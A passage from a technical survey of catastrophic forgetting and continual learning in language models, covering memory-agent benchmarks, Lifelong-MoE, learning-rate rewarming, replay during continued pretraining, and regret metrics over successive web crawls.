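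*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) runs an ordinary task stream this way. It keeps Qwen3.6-27B frozen and edits only the harness, the material around the model, through four tasks: multi-step questions, logical deduction, school mathematics, and questions that need outside knowledge. One editing method, designed to adapt quickly, reached the best final average, 66.2%, with 7.9% forgetting. A more cautious method had 1.3% forgetting but adapted less. Fine-tuning involves the same trade-off between adaptation and forgetting, though here no weights changed.

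The contents of an agent's memory matter as much as how it stores them. In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents with memories, all using the frozen model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They first estimated which tasks help or hurt each other by putting one task in the prompt as an example and checking whether three language models then did better or worse on another. They then gave each agent 100 tasks, 70% of them either helpful or harmful to one chosen task, and retested the agent on that task at intervals without updating its memory.

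The reference score comes from a test after five helpful warm-up tasks. Yang and colleagues separately average how far later scores rise above it, which they call backward transfer, and how far they fall below it, which they call forgetting. Random variation inflates both averages, so the difference between them is easier to interpret than either one alone. For HippoRAG-v2, which retrieves past work from its memory, scores on the chosen programming task averaged 5.0 points above the reference after mostly helpful histories (10.3 − 5.3) and 10.2 points below it after mostly harmful ones (6.0 − 16.2).

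The contrast disappeared on tasks that required using software tools over several turns. Seven of the eight agents had slightly lower forgetting scores after the supposedly harmful histories. A single example in a prompt may poorly predict which tasks will interfere in longer work.

### Continual Learning Bench and its gain score

A strong model can score well on most task streams without learning anything along the way. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate what a model learns during the stream from the ability it started with. Its six domains are software engineering, radio-spectrum monitoring, studies of disease and survival, database questions, poker, and sales forecasting. Each consists of a sequence of problems that share some hidden structure, such as a poker opponent's habits, which the agent can't know from pretraining and has to work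 out.

In the database domain, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices appear in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more reward for using fewer. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries as it goes. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent remembers becomes wrong.

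To find out how much the history helps, Asawa and colleagues run the same system on the same problems twice, once with its history and once starting afresh each time. The gain on problem $t$ is

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with history}} - r_t^{\text{without}}.$$

The run without history is the separate-prompt case from earlier, in which order has no effect by construction. Here it serves as the baseline. To compare domains, the researchers divide the average gain by the largest gain still possible:

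$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{with}} - \bar{r}^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{without}}}.$$

If a system averages 0.40 without history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. A negative gain means that the history lowered the system's average.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its full history in context, had the highest normalised gain, 25.4%. The coding agent Claude Code, using the same model, reached 23.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Systems that managed their memory more actively often did worse. ACE, which keeps a written playbook and updates it after each problem, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 at a cost of \$62.80 per run. GPT-5.4 with its full history in context gained 20.1% for \$18.40.

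The results behind these averages differ greatly between domains. Sonnet with its full history clearly learned in sales forecasting and spectrum monitoring, but hardly at all in poker, software engineering and the disease studies. In the disease studies, misleading correlations seem to have hurt its performance.

Gain is closer to forward transfer than to a measure of forgetting, because it is measured on the next problem and never on an old one. Asawa and colleagues split gain at the points where the environment changes, counting gain on the first problem after a change as stability, since the agent can draw only on older experience there, and gain on later problems as plasticity. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so nearly all its gain came from adapting within each phase. Even stability isn't a pure test of retention, because after the database migration an agent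 should discard some of what it knew.

In late November 2026, the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed only the original twelve systems, with slightly different scores, and none of the newest models. Sonnet's full-context system and Claude Code were tied at a gain of 0.241.

Newer models may make better use of their history. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports results from the research group Epoch AI on ten playthroughs of a board game. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially from one playthrough to the next. But playing one game repeatedly doesn't test whether a model can return to an older task after learning others.

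### What frozen weights protect

Tasks that appear only in the prompt don't change the model's weights. The weights change only if someone fine-tunes the model, which can damage in-context learning itself. However, the behaviour of the whole system stays the same only if each task gets its own clean context, and it can change a great deal when tasks share a prompt or a memory.

Interference in a prompt is also much easier to undo. Clearing the context and supplying the old task's examples again restores the old score, which is what the single-task baseline in Task Haystack measures. A developer can do this and still keep the newer tasks, whereas reloading an earlier checkpoint of a fine-tuned model recovers what it forgot but loses the newer tasks.

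Clearing the context also removes the benefits of experience. An agent that starts afresh with every database question will never be misled by an outdated table name, but it will have to work out the price format 40 times. A test of such agents has to measure both effects, so it can't rely on a frozen model's accuracy on separate prompts, which doesn't measure either one.

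## When pretraining moves to another language or kind of text

Continued pretraining runs on billions of tokens rather than thousands of labelled examples, so it can overwrite far more of what a model already knows. Chen and colleagues argued that corpus shift causes the real forgetting, based on a single stream of three corpora. Later experiments confirm that an abrupt change of text badly damages a model trained without protection against forgetting, but also show that a modest amount of replay prevents much of the damage.

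### Three corpora in a row

Pretraining began with English web text, moved through other languages, and ended with social media conversations. In the runs for which Chen and colleagues publish learning curves, each phase lasted 500,000 steps. At up to a million tokens per step, training could have gone through the first corpus three times, although they also say that the corpora held much more text than training used.

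They tested each corpus with tasks that draw on it. For English web text they used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions scored by word overlap with the right answer (F1). For the other languages they used WMT16, a translation test scored by BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference. For conversations they used the Ubuntu dialogue test and the average of 19 language-understanding tasks. They ran TriviaQA and WMT16 with one worked example in the prompt and no fine-tuning.

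The researchers chose very different corpora so that forgetting would be easy to see. Text in other languages should help with translation but not with English trivia, and conversations should help little with either. This is a sensible way to test a remedy, but the size of the losses is little help in predicting how much a model would forget after a milder change of text.

### Added experts, freezing and distillation

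The remedy, Lifelong-MoE, builds on GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model from Google. A normal transformer passes every token through the same feed-forward layers. GLaM replaces the feed-forward layer in every other block with several parallel ones, called experts. A small gating network scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the two that score highest. The large Lifelong-MoE therefore uses only 1.9 billion parameters for any one token, though it has 11 to 22 billion in total, depending on the phase.

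At each change of corpus, Chen and colleagues do three things:

1. They add experts, going from 16 per expert layer to 28 and then 32. Each new expert starts from the weights of an old one, because random starting weights worked poorly.
2. They freeze the old experts and the parts of the gating network that score them. The new experts keep training, and so do the attention and ordinary feed-forward layers, which all the corpora share.
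3. They add a distillation loss, which penalises the model for moving away from the old model's predictions.

With $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ for the predictions of the old and new models, the training loss is

$$L = -\sum_i \log p_{\text{new}}(x_{i+1}\mid x_{\le i}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \sum_v p_{\text{old}}(v\mid x_{\le i})\,\log p_{\text{new}}(v\mid x_{\le i}),$$

where $v$ runs over every possible next token and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Values of $\lambda$ above 1 made training unstable.

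Both sums are computed over the new corpus. While the model trains on conversations, the penalty compares its predictions on conversations with the old ones, so it protects predictions about web pages only indirectly. Freezing experts also gives incomplete protection, because the shared layers keep changing and a frozen expert starts to receive inputs unlike those it trained on.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately on a small version that started with four experts. These are some of its TriviaQA scores after all three corpora:

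| Experts in each phase | Frozen | $\lambda$ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | Nothing | 0 | 5.93 |
| 4, 4, 4 | Nothing | 1 | 6.96 |
| 4, 8, 16 | Nothing | 0 | 6.90 |
| 4, 8, 16 | Old experts and gating | 0 | 6.98 |
| 4, 5, 6 | Old experts and gating | 1 | 5.82 |
| 4, 7, 10 | Old experts and gating | 1 | 7.06 |

Distillation alone did almost as well as the full method (6.96 against 7.06), and the full method with only one new expert per switch did slightly worse than no protection. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so gaps of a tenth of a point mean little.

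The paper's appendix gives TriviaQA scores for models trained on a single corpus: 10.2 for English web text, 4.64 for other languages and 7.60 for conversations. It doesn't give the size of these models, but the scores suggest they are the small version. If so, the best small model at the end of the stream scored no higher on TriviaQA than the model trained only on conversations.

### What the large model's scores support

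Chen and colleagues compared the large Lifelong-MoE with two dense models, each of which uses all 1.7 billion of its parameters for every token. One used L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared distance between the new weights and the old. The other used replay, with earlier text making up 25% of the training data in the second and third phases.

| | After English web text | After other languages | After conversations |
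|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA F1: L2 | 25.23 | 17.00 | 12.99 |
| TriviaQA F1: replay | 25.23 | 12.23 | 14.18 |
| TriviaQA F1: Lifelong-MoE | 33.66 | 26.81 | 20.22 |
| Translation BLEU: L2 | 2.84 | 20.77 | 5.66 |
| Translation BLEU: replay | 2.84 | 12.34 | 7.54 |
| Translation BLEU: Lifelong-MoE | 4.41 | 22.63 | 19.16 |

On translation, Lifelong-MoE lost only 3.5 points during the conversation phase, while the L2 model lost 15.1 and ended with barely a quarter of its earlier score.

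The TriviaQA result is much weaker. Chen and colleagues report that their method lost 39.9% of its score and the L2 model 48.5%, but in points their method lost the most, 13.4 against 12.2 for L2 and 11.1 for replay. It finished ahead because it had an 8.4-point lead before any forgetting could occur, probably because it has many more parameters.

GLaM is a fairer comparison because it also has experts. It apparently went through the same three corpora, with a fixed number of experts and no freezing or distillation. It beat Lifelong-MoE on TriviaQA (21.76 against 20.22) and on the 19-task average (50.9 against 50.26). Lifelong-MoE won by one point on Ubuntu and by 19.16 to 6.97 on translation. Chen and colleagues attribute the TriviaQA result to GLaM's larger number of experts in the first phase. They report only GLaM's final scores, so readers can't work out how much it forgot.

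The joint-training baseline, a dense model trained on all three corpora together, scored 21.25 on TriviaQA, which is also below the 25.23 that a dense model reached after training on English web text alone. Some of the dense models' loss may therefore come from training on three kinds of text, rather than from training on them in sequence.

Chen and colleagues report only one order of the corpora and no repeated runs, even in the appendix. The expense makes this understandable, but smaller studies had done better. *Continual Pre-training of Language Models* (2023) trained a model on six domains in sequence, including restaurant reviews and medical papers, using five different orders, and ran its main comparison with five random seeds.

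Another problem is the learning rate. Chen and colleagues restart it at 0.01 in every phase and then lower it in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. By step 500,000 it has fallen to about a seventh of its starting value. Each change of corpus therefore also brings a sevenfold jump in the size of the updates, which may cause some of the damage.

The experiment shows that moving to very different text can cause heavy forgetting, but it included no task stream for comparison, so it doesn't establish that tasks cause less forgetting.

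### Rewarming the learning rate

Researchers raise the learning rate again because a model that continues at the low rate it reached by the end of pretraining may learn new text slowly. This is called rewarming, and *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) studied it on Pythia, an open model with 410 million parameters. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) followed with a larger study, *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*.

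Ibrahim and colleagues first trained a model with 405 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English corpus from 2020. To test a weak distribution shift, they continued training it on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a 2023 corpus that draws on many of the same English sources. To test a strong shift, they instead continued training it on 200 billion tokens of German web pages.

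Raising the learning rate again and then lowering it gave the best results on the new text. With a higher peak rate, the model learned more from the new text but also forgot more of what it had learned before, though the differences were small. Raising the rate more gradually made no lasting difference.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the harm from rewarming alone by rewarming a model's learning rate and continuing to train on the Pile. The loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1. With the same schedule and a switch to SlimPajama, it rose by up to 0.35. Doubling the peak learning rate raised these figures to 0.2 and 0.45. For a weak shift, between a quarter and a half of the initial damage could therefore come from the learning rate. The model also recovered slowly, so the restarts in the three-corpus stream likely added to the forgetting there, though their share was probably smaller because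 those corpora differed much more.

Developers can avoid the problem by holding the learning rate constant until a model is ready for release. They then copy the checkpoint and lower the rate only for the copy, and the next round of pretraining resumes from the original. Ibrahim and colleagues saw negligible forgetting with this schedule, but they tried it only on three portions of the same corpus. They report that DeepSeek did something similar when the kind of data changed, continuing from a checkpoint whose rate had not yet fallen and training on 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay. The model became much better at code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language.

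### How much replay it takes

Ibrahim and colleagues then added replay, keeping the total computation fixed, so every replayed token took the place of a new one. This table gives the average next-token loss at the end of training. Before the shift, the loss on the Pile was 2.17.

| Replay share | Pile loss after SlimPajama | Pile loss after German | German loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
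| 1% | 2.26 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not run | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Joint training | 2.17 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Training on German without replay raised the model's perplexity on the Pile from 8.8 to 35. With 1% replay it rose only to 17, and with 25% replay to 10. The model with 25% replay trained on 50 billion fewer German tokens than the model without replay, but its German loss was only 0.05 higher and still lower than that of joint training. Its average loss over the two languages equaled that of the joint-training baseline. Updating the English model this way takes 200 billion tokens of training, while retraining from scratch on both corpora takes 500 billion.

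Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers didn't remove duplicates between the German training and test text. The effects in the table are large enough that neither problem is likely to matter much.

Average loss can hide damage to particular abilities, though. With 25% replay, loss on the Pile ended 0.16 above its starting point, but the model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell by a third, from 9.0% to 6.0%. Chen and colleagues' replay baseline used the same share of old text and also did badly on TriviaQA. Rare facts may need more repetition than general English does.

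The results were similar at 10 billion parameters, where Ibrahim and colleagues ran only the weak shift. Without replay, the loss on the Pile rose by 0.23, compared with 0.27 in the small model. With 5% replay, it rose by 0.04. The large model averaged 47.7 across 13 test scores, close to 48.0 for joint training, but it was nine points behind on MMLU. The researchers suspect this is due to the limited amount of training data.

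### One domain at a time

Replay and rewarming worked less well when the text changed many times. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a model on SlimPajama's seven sources one after another, from the largest (156 billion tokens of web crawl) to the smallest (10 billion tokens from Stack Exchange). They used replay throughout and rewarmed the learning rate for each source. The results were poor, and the model had particular trouble learning the new sources. The researchers suspect that both the repeated rewarming and the repeated shifts contributed. They call the one-at-a-time setting "unnecessarily difficult" and advise developers to mix their sources whenever they can.

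*Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models* (Yıldız, Punia and colleagues, 2024) reached a more hopeful result with many more domains. The study trained four sizes of GPT-2 on 159 domains of Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, one after another, with no replay. In one run, each domain was similar to the one before, so the model trained on all the Wikipedia domains before the papers. In the other run, the order was random. The table gives the average perplexity over all the domains.

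| Model | Before | Similar order: just after each domain | Similar order: at the end | Random order: just after each domain | Random order: at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (117 million) | 27.90 | 19.46 | 27.52 | 21.04 | 22.47 |
| Medium (345 million) | 21.54 | 16.58 | 20.11 | 16.84 | 19.01 |
| Large (774 million) | 18.89 | 14.33 | 18.68 | 15.13 | 17.19 |
| XL (1.5 billion) | 17.36 | 12.28 | 15.29 | 13.89 | 15.24 |

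The similar order was better for learning each new domain, since the model had just read something close to it. But by the end, the small model had lost nearly all its gains in that order, while it kept most of them in the random order. The order made almost no difference to the largest model's final score.

Performance dropped on whichever text the model was trained on first. When Yıldız and colleagues put the papers before Wikipedia, the final model became worse on the papers and better on Wikipedia. Scores on other tasks followed the same pattern. In GPT-2 Medium, arithmetic scores got worse during the Wikipedia phase and mostly improved during the papers phase, while general knowledge scores did the opposite.

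Random order probably helps because it works like replay. The average domain has only about 40 million tokens, and another from a related field soon follows. The seven sources of SlimPajama were hundreds or thousands of times longer, which gave the model far more time to forget earlier sources. However, Yıldız and colleagues shuffled the domains only once, so a different random order might give a different result.

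They also describe the random order as producing positive backward transfer, but their baseline is the original GPT-2, before it had trained on any of the domains. This comparison is useful for showing whether the stream as a whole improved the model, but it doesn't show whether the model kept what it learned. Measured in the usual way, from just after each domain, the small model's perplexity rose from 21.04 to 22.47, so it still forgot a little.

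### When a model runs out of room

Yıldız and colleagues noticed that later domains in the random order caused more forgetting than earlier ones, and suggested that the models were running out of capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea directly by pretraining 6-million-parameter models mainly on English, then training them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their predictions on English text.

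A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish with almost no decline in English, but for a model of the same size pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, any gain in Spanish came with some decline in English. Among models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less.

This supports the reason Chen and colleagues gave for adding experts, at least for small models with very long training. The German experiment may show the same limit. The joint-training model read as much of the Pile as the English-only model, but its loss on the Pile was 2.26 instead of 2.17. The weak shift showed no such increase, perhaps because the two English corpora have so much in common.

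Marek and colleagues also found a way to use replay without the original text, by generating the replay data with the model itself. Before training on new data, they give the model only the marker that begins a document and let it continue, which produces text much like its pretraining corpus. During training, they penalise the new model for changing its predictions on these samples. The penalty is close to the distillation loss in Lifelong-MoE, except that it applies to text like the old corpus rather than to the new corpus.

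They tried this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, fine-tuned to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Self-generated text prevented almost all losses on three tests of science and general knowledge. Olmo 3's pretraining text worked just as well, as long as the penalty compared predictions. But ordinary next-token training on the Olmo text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because it gave Llama another new corpus to learn.

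This Llama model was the only one with a billion parameters or more, and most of the others had fewer than 50 million. Low learning rates reduced forgetting but needed many more steps, while replay allowed fast training at high rates with little forgetting. Because most of the models were so small, this finding may not carry over to large ones.

### Replay in larger models

In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of much larger and newer models, from the Qwen and Nemotron families, on German or on legal text. The table shows the German results. The first number in each cell is the rise in loss on general text, and the second is the drop in multiple-choice test scores, in points.

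| Model | No replay | 32% replay | Replay on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.419 / 10.8 | 0.019 / 3.9 | 0.028 / 6.1 |
| Nemotron-30B | 0.437 / 5.0 | 0.130 / 2.3 | 0.076 / 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.483 / 9.1 | 0.027 / 4.4 | 0.024 / 5.0 |

For each model, the German loss was nearly the same with all three methods, so replay barely affected how well the models learned German. Replay prevented 70% to 95% of the rise in general loss, but only about half to two thirds of the drop on the tests. The TriviaQA scores of the 405-million-parameter model showed the same mismatch. Without replay, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen lost about as much as the 9-billion one, so size alone did not reduce the loss here.

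These models' test scores fell by 5 to 11 points when pretraining moved to German without replay. That is between the average drops on general tests for the two Llama-2 models trained on the TRACE task stream. The models and tests are too different for a ranking, but these figures don't support the claim that only corpus shift causes real forgetting.

Replay on demand, Thede and colleagues' own method, adjusts the amount of replay during training by scoring every candidate passage and putting the highest-scoring half into the next batch. For new text, the score is the model's current loss minus the loss of a specialist model that has already learned the new corpus, which measures how much is left to learn. For old text, it is the current loss minus the original model's loss, which measures how much the model has forgotten.

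If the model's loss on a German passage is 2.0 and the specialist's is 1.8, the passage scores 0.2. An English passage whose loss has risen from 1.5 to 1.8 scores 0.3 and takes priority. At the start of training the model has forgotten nothing, so old passages all score zero and it trains mostly on new text. By the end, replay made up 19% to 32% of each batch.

The scores also showed that the model forgets some kinds of text more than others, which a fixed replay mixture doesn't account for. When Nemotron-12B learned German, the method replayed some kinds of general web text at up to 2.1 times their share of the old corpus, and mathematics textbooks at less than their share.

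The main drawback is that the specialist needs its own training run on the new corpus before the main run begins. The specialist can be smaller than the main model, and a 4-billion-parameter specialist worked for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen. In the table, the two largest models reused batches that smaller models had selected.

Thede and colleagues had no access to Qwen's pretraining text, so they used Nemotron's instead. Nemotron's text reduced forgetting even with ordinary next-token training, unlike the Olmo text in the Llama experiment, though it improved test results less than it improved the loss. Substitute text evidently works for some models and not others, so developers should compare the results with a run without replay.

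*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) combines replay with Reptile, which periodically moves the weights only part of the way towards their newly trained values. This favours updates that suit both old and new text. Adding Reptile improved both retention and new learning at every model size tested, and required very little extra computation.

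### Avoiding the switch

A developer who already has both kinds of text can avoid an abrupt switch by mixing them throughout training. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using 5% of a training budget for unusual data: computer code, sequences of matched brackets, or patterns generated by simple grid simulations. In one set of runs, the model trained on this data first and then only on English web text. In the other, the unusual data made up 5% of every batch.

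The models trained on the data first began to forget it as soon as the English text started, while the models trained on some of it in every batch kept improving on it until the end of training, with the same total computation. The models forgot code too, even though code shares many words with English, so they weren't just losing symbols that English doesn't use. In most of the paper's two-stage runs, the learning rate also restarts at the switch, which may have made the forgetting worse.

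Keeping the data in every batch didn't significantly improve the models' English. It also differs from the usual form of replay because the model never stops training on the old data. Mixing from the start only works for text that a developer already has, so it can't include web pages published after pretraining begins.

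## When pretraining moves to newer web crawls

New pages keep appearing on the web after a model's pretraining ends, and only further training can get them into the weights. This shift is much milder than a switch to German, because next year's web looks a lot like this year's. But the web keeps changing, so small losses could add up over many updates.

Most open pretraining datasets take their web text from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly publishes snapshots of the web, called crawls, each containing two to three billion pages. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how far this text drifts. Using three datasets built from the crawls, they trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year's text and tested every model on every year. Loss, relative to that of a model trained on the test year, rose with the gap between the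 training and test years. The increase was larger when an older model was tested on newer text than when a newer model was tested on older text.

Each of these models was trained on data from only one year, so a newer model's extra loss on old text isn't forgetting. The extra loss does roughly indicate how much a model could forget, since a model that had completely forgotten an old crawl but learned a newer one should do about as badly on the old text. Some of the drift also comes from changes in what the crawler collects. The mix of subjects changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl began to cover many more sites.

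### Eleven years of crawls in order

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 114 crawls of English text, dated from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on the crawls in order. The first 110 billion tokens of every run come from the May 2013 crawl, and the rest come in equal shares from the other 113. In a run of 220 billion tokens, the first crawl supplies half the tokens and each later one just under 1 billion. In a run of 440 billion, the first supplies a quarter and each later one about 2.9 billion.

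The heavy start imitates a developer who already has plenty of text and won't wait years for a usable model. The researchers also kept information from later crawls out of earlier ones. For example, they dropped a popular quality filter because it had been trained on data from all the months.

The alternative to updating a model is to retrain it from scratch. Li and colleagues trained seven models this way, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart, each on equal amounts of text from every crawl available by its cutoff. Each model trained on as many tokens as a 220-billion-token run had used by that date. Together, the models used 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as one 440-billion-token run.

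### The regret matrix

Some months of web text are harder to predict than others, so raw losses from different months aren't comparable. Li and colleagues subtract the loss of a reference model, the one they retrained in July 2024 on all the crawls together. If $E_{i,j}$ is a model's average next-token loss on crawl $j$ after training on crawl $i$, and $E_j^*$ is the reference model's loss on crawl $j$, the regret is

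$$R_{i,j} = E_{i,j} - E_j^*.$$

Lower is better, and a negative value means that the model beat the reference. With $T$ crawls, three averages summarise the matrix:

$$\text{Current} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{i,i}, \qquad \text{Backward} = \frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j<i} R_{i,j}, \qquad \text{Forward} = \frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j>i} R_{i,j}.$$

The evaluation separately covers the crawl a model has just trained on (which the paper calls "in-distribution"), older crawls, and later crawls. To save computation, the researchers test only 12 checkpoints, about one per year.

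Here is an invented example with three crawls. The bottom-left entry could come from a model with a loss of 2.62 on crawl 1, compared with 2.50 for the reference model.

| | Crawl 1 | Crawl 2 | Crawl 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After crawl 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| After crawl 2 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| After crawl 3 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Current regret, the average of the diagonal, is 0.01. Backward regret, the average of the three entries below the diagonal, is 0.08, and forward regret, the average of the three above it, is 0.15.

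Backward regret has the opposite sign from the backward transfer used for task streams, and it compares the model with a reference model instead of with its own earlier score. A model therefore can't do well on backward regret just by having little to forget. However, backward regret also counts anything the model never learned, so it has to be read alongside current regret.

### What replay did

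Without replay, the learning rate rises at the start of each crawl and falls again by the end. Li and colleagues tried a decaying schedule, in which the peak rate also falls from one crawl to the next. They also tried two main versions of replay. "Half replay" uses half of each crawl's budget for the new text and divides the other half evenly among all the older crawls. "Equal shares" divides the budget evenly among all the crawls so far, so by the end the new crawl gets less than 1% of it.

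These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model with 440 billion tokens:

| Method | Backward | Current | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| No replay, decaying schedule | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay, decaying schedule | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
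| Equal shares | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Seven retrained models | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

A backward regret of 0.082 means that perplexity on older crawls was about 8.5% higher than the reference model's. Half replay with the decaying schedule removed that gap but somewhat worsened performance on the newest crawl. It also beat the retrained models on current and forward regret, because a model retrained every two years is usually out of date.

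The −0.002 looks better than it is, though, because the reference model trained on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the runs in the table. When the updated model also trained on 220 billion, backward regret was 0.072 without replay and 0.025, about a third as much, with half replay and the decaying schedule. Without replay, doubling the training on each new crawl lowered current regret from 0.027 to −0.011 but raised backward regret from 0.072 to 0.082.

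Model size mattered much less than replay. With 220 billion tokens and no replay, the 1-billion-parameter model had a backward regret of 0.079, compared with 0.072 for the larger model.

The researchers chose the learning rate using only the first ten crawls, since a developer in 2014 couldn't have tuned a model on text from 2024. The best peak rate was 0.0001, a thirtieth of the rate for the first crawl. At this rate, backward regret was only 0.002 over those ten crawls but 0.072 over the full stream, so a short trial would have missed nearly all of the forgetting. At ten times the rate, backward regret over the full stream was 0.197.

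### Where old text helps and where it hurts

Li and colleagues also tested the models on dated text from particular fields. They used accepted answers from Stack Exchange's mathematics site and its programming site, Stack Overflow, as well as documentation for successive versions of two Python libraries, NumPy (numerical work) and PyTorch (machine learning). The table shows backward regret with 440 billion tokens.

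| Test | No replay | Half replay | Equal shares | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 0.048 | 0.000 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.008 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.020 | 0.020 | 0.106 | 0.035 |

Mathematics changes slowly, and the crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful for it. NumPy dates from 1995 and also appears most in the early crawls. Without replay, the model improved on NumPy until 2016 and then got worse until 2024. Replay brings back older text that is still useful for both mathematics and NumPy.

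PyTorch came out in 2016, so the earliest crawls contain nothing about it, and replaying them uses tokens that could have gone to newer pages. This explains how replay can hurt performance even on "old" documentation. The oldest PyTorch version tested is from 2021, later than most of the replayed text. Answers on Stack Overflow also go out of date quickly, and using less old text improved all three averages there.

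The models retained facts in Wikipedia fairly well. The researchers measured loss only on proper nouns in passages that were unchanged between two versions of the encyclopedia. Backward regret was 0.026 without replay, 0.017 with half replay and 0.013 for the retrained models. Performance on a given month often peaked years after the matching crawl, even without replay, so later crawls must have contained the same facts. Loss over whole pages is also affected by changes in formatting, so some of the 0.082 may come from forgetting old page layouts, which would matter to few users.

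### A static average that hardly moves

These differences almost disappear on a static benchmark. Li and colleagues tested the final 3-billion-parameter models on 22 standard tasks whose answers don't depend on the date, including school science questions and common-sense completions. Average scores for the 440-billion-token runs were between 48.8 and 50.1 across all methods, compared with 50.6 for the model retrained in July 2024. Repeated runs of one method varied by about 0.3.

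The model trained without replay averaged 49.6, slightly above the 49.3 of the model with half replay and the decaying schedule. This average does not reveal the gap of almost 9% between the two models' perplexities on older crawls.

The test can show little loss, because the checkpoint trained only on the 2013 crawl already scored 48.5, and a decade of newer text and a full retraining together added about two points. Models seem to learn the general knowledge and language that these tasks need from a crawl of any date.

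The order of the crawls may explain little of the shortfall against retraining. When the researchers started from the 2013 checkpoint and trained on the other 113 crawls all at once, the model scored 49.9. Training on so many tokens from 2013 could account for much of the remaining gap.

### Updating models that are already finished

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied a shorter update that starts from a much stronger model in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. They continued pretraining six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on crawls from after each model's training cutoff. Five of the models had a cutoff of December 2023, and their new text ran from March 2024 to June 2025. Gemma-3-1B had a later cutoff, so its new text began in August 2024.

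The text came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from Common Crawl. In most runs, the researchers used the 6 billion tokens rated highest for quality. A broader set of 40 billion tokens gave little or no further improvement. The researchers did not use replay.

The main test was Daily Oracle, which turns each day's news into true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. The researchers split the questions into those from before and after each model's cutoff and scored the answers by macro-F1. This metric averages the scores for each possible answer, so a model can't do well by answering "yes" every time. The table orders the models by their amount of pretraining text relative to their size.

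| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Change after the cutoff | Change before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Average | | +0.043 | +0.027 |

The average score rose on both old and new questions. The model with the most pretraining for its size did worst, which resembles Springer and colleagues' finding that long pretraining can make a model harder to adapt. With only six models, that pattern could easily be due to chance.

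The average over thirteen standard tasks stayed within 0.01 of the starting checkpoint for every model. Scores on some individual tasks changed more, as they did with the 2013 to 2024 stream. CommonsenseQA fell from 0.57 to 0.50 for OLMo2-1B and from 0.64 to 0.58 for OLMo2-7B. Öncel and colleagues write that no other task lost more than 0.02, but their detailed results show OLMo2-7B dropping from 0.92 to 0.88 on arithmetic. OLMo2-1B gained 0.10 on BoolQ, a reading test, which helped offset its losses.

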